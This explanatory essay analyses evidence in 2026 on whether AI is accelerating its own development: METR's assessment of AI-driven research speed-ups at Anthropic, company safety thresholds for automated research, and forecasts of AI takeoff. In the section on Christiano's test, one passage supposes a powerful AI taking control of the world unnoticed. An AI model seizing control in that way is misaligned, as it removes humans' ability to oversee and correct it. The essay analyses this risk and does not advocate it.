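In spring 2026, a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, prompted an argument about whether the pace had changed again. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not release it to the public. The company had scored the model on its own version of Epoch's index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a straight line on this index, and Mythos Preview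 was well above that line.

To measure the change, Anthropic split the series at an earlier model and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a ratio of 1.86 when the split is at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), with the pace rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. It reports a ratio of 4.28 when the split is at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), with the pace rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

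The results differ so much because one new model accounts for most of the later slope. Suppose a model is 6 points above a trend of 15.5 points a year, and an analyst draws a line to it from an earlier point on the trend. If that point is two months earlier, the new slope is 51.5 points a year, or 3.3 times the old one. If it is a year earlier, the new slope is 21.5 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Neither slope measures how fast later models will improve. Only results from those models could show whether the gap stays at about 6 points or grows.

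*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates what a lasting speed-up might mean. It starts from an estimated time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and assumes that the horizon doubles every month. By the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person more than five years of full-time work. The article describes the numbers as extremely uncertain and the jump as probably an outlier. Anthropic wrote that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

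Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line. This was only weak evidence against a faster pace, because Mythos Preview seems to belong to a larger, more expensive class of models than the Opus series.

A company can also jump ahead of its own trend without changing the industry's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and might have just caught up. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the public scale, roughly on trend. Todd thought Anthropic's version of the index probably gave more weight to long coding tasks. Todd considered the most plausible explanations to be chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested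 a model about five times as large.

Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. A straight line through the 11 record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 rises 13.4 points a year. It gives 159.4 for 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and 161.1 for 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The models scored 161.7 and 162.5, so both were above the line, but the gap did not grow: it was 2.3 points for the first and 1.4 for the second.

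In Epoch AI's September data, which run to mid-August, no later model beat Fable 5. If the best score had risen by 28.8 points a year, the lower of Anthropic's two estimates, it would have gained about 10 points in the four months after Mythos Preview. It rose to only 1 or 2 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. The two scales differ, but not by enough to explain the shortfall, so Mythos Preview looks much more like a single jump in scores than the start of a faster trend.

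### The record in November 2026

The question returned in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, and the Epoch Brief, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a record score of 174 two days later. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. It roughly tied with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

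The September trend line gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Both models were about 6 points above the trend, at the edge of that range. If the pace had doubled in June, the index would have reached almost 174 by 9 November. A one-time jump of 6 points would have produced the same score.

The apparent pace also depends on the starting date. The record rose at about 27 points a year from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, but at about 21 points a year when measured from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Starting in June makes progress look faster because part of the autumn gain made up for a summer lull. No new record was set that summer, and by late August the best score was about 2.5 points below the trend line.

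Changes in the index may explain some of the gap. Scores can move after a model's release as Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra 166 points, while the November newsletter gave it 169. If scores near the top have all risen by 3 points since September, Fable 5.2 is only about 3 points above the old trend.

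The next few releases should help show which explanation is right. If the pace doubled in June, the record should reach about 181 in early February 2027. If the record instead jumped 6 points in November and then returned to its old pace, it should reach about 177.5 by then. These forecasts are only 3.5 points apart, so even February's scores may not be enough to tell.

### What the measures leave out

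The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. AI companies have worked hard on both, and answers in these fields are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned that other skills may not have improved as quickly.

Even within these two fields, one overall score can hide uneven progress. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A method that improved only mathematical ability could raise the overall index, and that rise could look like a general change of pace.

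Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. METR rated the "messiness" of its longer tasks on a scale from 0 to 16, with points for features that make real projects hard to specify or judge. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that these tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Epoch AI has tried to make its tests more like real work by giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average in October. In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tests are too new to show whether progress on such work has sped up.

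Time horizons are also hard to measure precisely for very capable models, because the tests contain few very long tasks. In the data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours, with an uncertainty range from 1.8 to about 20 hours. If time horizons double every three months, that range covers more than ten months of progress. Todd estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR's longest task took 30 hours. The tests could therefore show that the model was very capable, but not how far above the trend it was.

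Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14 hours half the time, but only tasks of about one hour 80% of the time. Todd found it slightly above trend at the 50% success rate and on trend or slightly below at 80%. A forecaster who saw only the 50% figure would have been more inclined to expect a speed-up.

Public scores are also a poor guide to models that companies keep private, which is one reason METR's access to Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 was valuable. A company may use a model internally for months before announcing it, or give the public a restricted version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations.

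A constant delay between building and releasing models shifts the public record later without changing its slope, but a changing delay can look like a change of pace. Suppose companies improve their internal models by a steady 14 points a year, and over one year they cut the delay before release from six months to three. The public would see 15 months of progress in 12, and the index would rise 17.5 points instead of 14.

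## Finding out whether AI is causing its own speed-up

Suppose two AI companies both double their rate of progress in the same year, from 14 index points a year to 28. The first found a better training method, and the second had its AI do part of the research. Their scores look identical, but the first will stay at 28 points a year until somebody finds another better method. The second will have a better AI research assistant next year and may speed up again, so it is the only one of the two that could be approaching a threshold.

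AI can also cause one speed-up without causing the next, for example if it takes over all of a company's programming and nothing else. A forecaster therefore has to find out whether AI caused the faster pace and whether better AI would raise it further. Nearly all the evidence is inside the companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is dated 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, headcount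 and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR limited this claim to well-specified tasks and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The blogger Zvi quotes METR's summary at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

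The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is roughly two years of earlier progress in one. Anthropic had itself reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

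The confidence interval covers only one way of doing the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up.

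The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. If the index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 28.5, the ratio is 1.9. But if the 15 points came from an unusually slow period and the normal pace was 19, the ratio is only 1.5. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, and that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. It also gave reasons why its estimate might be too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, lists among them signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. The METR staff who worked on the project did not all agree, but most accepted the estimate of about two.

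### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

Measuring AI's effect directly would require running Anthropic twice, once with AI and once without. METR instead relied partly on ruling out other causes. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but steady growth in computing power can explain only steady progress. Computing power could explain a doubled pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR was confident that this was not the cause.

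Other explanations are harder to exclude. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes METR's view that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8, and without it the pace would be 1.2. In the earlier model of partly automated research, this makes g about 0.4, well below the critical value of 1. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a g of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. These values are somewhat too low, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, but they are still mostly higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Ramez Naam's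 estimate.

Ruling out causes works only if the researchers have thought of all the important ones. For example, Anthropic's staff might have become better at reinforcement learning with practice. METR recognised that it might have given such causes too little weight.

METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no clear bottleneck, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more detail. Even if METR is right, Anthropic could keep improving its models at twice the old pace for a year without speeding up further.

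So far, AI has mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers. KSL quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

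Much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The 80% figure is therefore an expert opinion that outsiders cannot check, though they can at least compare the 1.9 figure with scores on the public index.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially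 and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

McCandlish's argument is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from everyone. Zvi proposed showing the full report to the US Congress, which would allow a second judgement without publishing the details.

### Why self-reported productivity is weak evidence

In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain doesn't mean an equal gain for the whole company.

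METR had seen how wrong such answers can be. In a trial in early 2025, it asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Otherwise, they might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, making it look more helpful than it was. Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had reduced the time they took by about 20%, but it had increased it by about 20%, according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026).

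The slowdown found in the trial is out of date, because AI models have improved enormously since then. Kwa adds that inexperience with AI explains part of the misjudgement, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it. But the trial still shows that people can misjudge whether a tool helped them with a task, as well as how much it helped.

METR has not been able to replace it with an equally good measurement. In a later survey, engineers and researchers estimated on average that AI roughly doubled their output. Kwa reports that by then developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a new trial of the same kind. Their reluctance suggests that AI helps them. It also creates a problem for any future trial, because if the people who gain most refuse to take part, the results will leave them out.

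In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found it to be little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic later reported that its staff estimated AI made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains what this would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

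### What eight times as much code implies

Measuring output avoids asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Kwa tried to work out how much more research this represents. He stressed that the conclusion was his own and that some colleagues at METR disagreed.

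Code is only one part of research, which also involves choosing questions, planning experiments and interpreting results. The simplest version of Kwa's model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If β is a half, code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

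This formula assumes that researchers can replace other work with code to a moderate degree. The elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for capital and labour, measures how easily they can do so. Kwa tried a range of elasticities, and the answer barely changed.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
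|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When the elasticity is high, they spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour can explain the eightfold rise. The two effects nearly cancel, partly because eight happens to be close to 7.4, the approximate multiple of code output at which the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity.

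AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa lowered his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times to allow for this, and settled on about 2.5.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before AI. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added more lines for comparable tasks, though the data were sparse (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57 times as many). If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and the gain in research output falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase than that, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to eight.

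Researchers may also use AI to write code of little value. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have used it to make a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have built by hand. A commenter on Kwa's post said that people could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of AI research, eight times as much code could produce far less than 2.8 times as much progress.

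Code can pass automated tests without being good. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A researcher who works twice as fast does not make the company twice as fast, because experiments also need chips. Kwa used a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

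pace of research = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, the different claims about Anthropic's staff imply very different speeds for the company.

| Figure for each researcher | Speed-up of researchers | Implied pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times |
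| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |

If the polls were right, AI alone would have made Anthropic almost four times as fast, which is above the upper end of METR's range. Kwa's estimate fits METR's better. METR's guess of 80% implies that AI has raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, which is also a factor of about 1.7. The match is this close partly by luck, since both figures are very uncertain and Kwa's covers an earlier part of the year. Still, the two methods start from different data, one from lines of code and the other from test scores and internal records.

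For AI to drive its own improvement without much human help, it has to come up with new ideas as well as carry out old ones. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 statement, quoted by Kwa, that the gains were concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". If people still have to supply the main ideas, they will eventually become the bottleneck.

### How companies define accelerated research

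AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for accelerated research, which the companies use to decide when they need stronger precautions. Each company sets its thresholds on some measure of progress, and they don't have to match the point where runaway growth begins.

Anthropic's threshold is AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Its 2025 policy also had a threshold for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 similarly cover both how fast research is going and how much of it AI can do.

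| Company | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | AI could replace an entry-level researcher (2025 policy) |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | An AI research scientist better than any human |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

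The OpenAI entries describe Critical, the company's highest level of risk. A doubling of pace would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

None of the speed thresholds measures feedback strength, g. A company whose g settled at 0.5 would cross Anthropic's line and then stop speeding up. A company working at only 1.5 times its old pace, but with g rising quickly, would be in more danger of runaway growth. The tests of automation are more relevant because they assess whether AI could do the research without people.

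It also matters whether a threshold applies to the whole speed-up or only to AI's part. Kwa worked through a case in which computing power grows eightfold in two years while each researcher becomes 3.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, research becomes about five times as fast, but AI's help accounts for only a factor of two. This case would only just reach Anthropic's threshold, which excludes the effect of extra computing power.

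The same distinction affects how to read METR's findings. If the whole increase counts, doubling the old pace meets Anthropic's threshold. If AI caused only 80% of the increase, a company working at twice its old pace is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI to have doubled it. METR's range extends to 3, so it does not rule this out.

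### Why Anthropic acted on a forecast

Anthropic's statements about its own threshold changed quickly in 2026. In April it said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August it said in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

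No available method can distinguish a true value of 1.97 from a true value of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

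In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, four days after METR published its review, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

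A company has a good practical reason to act on a forecast, because a doubled pace could stay within the public index's expected range for about five months, and finding its cause takes longer. If the company waited for proof, it would make at least as much progress as it used to make in ten months before taking the precautions that the threshold is supposed to trigger. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment to its prospectus that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

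However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic can base one on internal evidence that it does not publish. Its declaration is evidence that the company expects AI to double its pace of research, but not additional evidence that AI has already done so.

Declaring the threshold met also has less serious consequences for Anthropic than it once might have. The company's earlier policy was to stop training if its models passed certain thresholds and it could not be sure they were safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses in February 2026. One executive argued that it made no sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors kept going. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action rather than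 a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Rodriguez writes that by the time AI doubles the company's pace of research, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

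## What forecasters predicted and how they revised

A forecast that "the singularity is coming" is hard to score, because people can disagree afterwards about whether it came. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. AI Impacts records his prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

### Christiano's doubling test

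The "slow takeoff" that Christiano expected would still be much faster than recent economic growth. World output would double in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas its latest doubling took 19 years. Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can replace people at any work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year. In the first row of the table, AI output starts at 1 and triples every year. In the second, it starts at 0.002 and grows tenfold every year.

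| Total output in year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output triples each year | 101 | 106 | 115 | 136 | 194 | 359 | 848 |
| AI output grows tenfold each year | 100 | 103 | 106 | 111 | 133 | 316 | 2,119 |

If AI output triples each year, total output more than triples between years 1 and 5 before it first doubles within a single year, and Christiano would be right. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by a third in four years and then more than doubles in the next, and he would be wrong. The dividing line is roughly threefold growth a year. Even on the slower path, annual growth in total output rises from 9% to 42% in two years, which would feel sudden to anyone living through it.

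Christiano expected the slower path because he thought a weaker version of a powerful AI is easier to build and so should come earlier. If the weaker version is already very useful, the economy will speed up before the powerful one exists. The main counterexample is the human brain. A chimpanzee's brain is a weaker version of ours, but chimpanzees have never had an economy. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful.

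The result of his test can come too late to help anyone. A powerful AI might take control of the world while output was still growing by 5% a year, and the statistics would show nothing unusual beforehand. The test also doesn't specify dates, so people who agree about the path can still disagree by decades about when it starts.

### What researchers and forecasting panels expected

In its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years. The median answer was 20% both times.

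Researchers have changed their minds much more about when such machines will arrive. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which they saw a 50% chance of this as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the December 2024 result only in September 2026, so it leaves out nearly two years of progress.

The wording of the question affects the answer more than any of this. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2024, they gave a date of 2042 for automating every task and 2098 for automating every occupation, although occupations consist of tasks. Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and the survey probably included too few people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

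The predicted date moved earlier in all three revisions, which is only weak evidence that researchers are slow to adjust. Forecasters who use all their evidence should revise in either direction about equally often, because anyone who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now. Even then, three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2025 it reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. But it had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. If every panelist were certain that 23 out of 100 would choose "rapid", the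 average answer would be 23%, but no panelist would expect most of the panel to choose it. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports, they expected the American economy to grow by only 3.3% a year in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. At 3.5%, output takes about 20 years to double, so these economists could accept extremely capable AI without expecting either of Christiano's doublings. The experts in this study disagreed mostly about what such AI would do to the economy.

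*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, if it comes this century. It defines AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Between 20 April and 11 May, the panel also made a narrower forecast that can be checked sooner, of the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours, from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the experts expected in eight months had happened before the survey closed.

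Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same tendency to underestimate AI progress in 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own 2025 forecasts were also too slow. Many people expected progress to be too slow, but a steeper trend would explain their errors as well as a threshold would.

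### Interest rates as a market forecast

Investors lose money when they forecast badly, so some researchers look for a forecast in market prices. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. If fewer people save, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

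A common approximation is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and nobody fears extinction, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Expected growth of 19%, enough for Christiano's four-year doubling, gives 20%. Long-term rates in 2023 were nowhere near that, and the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. In July 2026 the Stanford tracker rated real interest rates as mild evidence of a transformation.

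A low rate may only mean that investors have not thought about the question. In most markets, a few well-informed traders can correct a wrong price, but here they might have to wait years for other investors to agree, and could run out of money first. Traders who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to make the bet, because they would not live to spend the profit.

A higher rate is just as hard to interpret. Governments may be borrowing more, or companies may be raising money for data centres, whether or not those data centres lead to a threshold. If investors give a 5% chance to growth of 19% and otherwise expect 2%, their average forecast rises by only 0.85 percentage points, and ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide the effect on the rate. People might also save more if they expect AI to take their jobs, which would push rates down. Expecting prosperity and expecting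 extinction both raise the rate, so a higher rate doesn't show which one investors expect.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI gradually takes over its research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as the most detailed public account of rapid progress through automated AI research. The story gives figures for how much faster the company improves its algorithms with AI than it would without.

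| Date in the scenario | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | 4 times |
| September 2027 | 50 times |

In the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to become as important as electricity or the internet, but only over decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of products and from adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations can change. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. On this view, a jump in what AI can do in a laboratory need not cause a jump elsewhere, and no single date separates the world before AI from the world after it.

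Part of the disagreement is therefore about the delay between capable AI and its wide use. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander estimated the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gave a 25% chance that it would be under 3 years and a 50% chance that it would be under 10. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most of the jobs where they were useful, and he thought AI had so far spread faster in nearly every way.

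The evidence from 2026 on *AI 2027* is mixed. In February the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In a comment on that estimate, AI Futures Project (2026) explained that the scenario's starting estimate of how much AI helped programmers in early 2025 was too high, because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed them down. By November the project thought AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date.

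Ramez Naam disagreed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He wrote that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario projects. He also found that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario projects, so the gap widened. AI could still be speeding up research if Naam is right, since it can help a team by doing many short tasks. But the later part of the scenario requires AI that can run long projects without help, and Naam's figures are evidence against such AI arriving on schedule.

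Narayanan and Kapoor have the better record on the wider economy. National statistics showed no decisive sign of a transformation in July, and workers used generative AI for only a small share of their hours in 2025. But *AI 2027* does not predict explosive economic growth by 2026 either, so these figures hardly help to choose between the two forecasts. They differ much more about what should be happening inside AI companies. If AI has doubled the pace of research at one of them, it has begun to speed up its own development, and slow adoption elsewhere would not stop that.

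### The revisions of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed several well-known forecasts within two weeks. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, which had already moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

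By August the project had a new method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how many times as fast software engineers work with AI, subtracted 1 and extrapolated the remainder. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times after a year and five times after 18 months. The group preferred this method to time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation. Its forecast dates moved only slightly.

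Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their timelines a lot in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. According to Zvi, Lifland's median had been about 2030.

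Their main reason was METR's report, whose figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The group calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms, so they are not directly comparable. If half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from growing computing power, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

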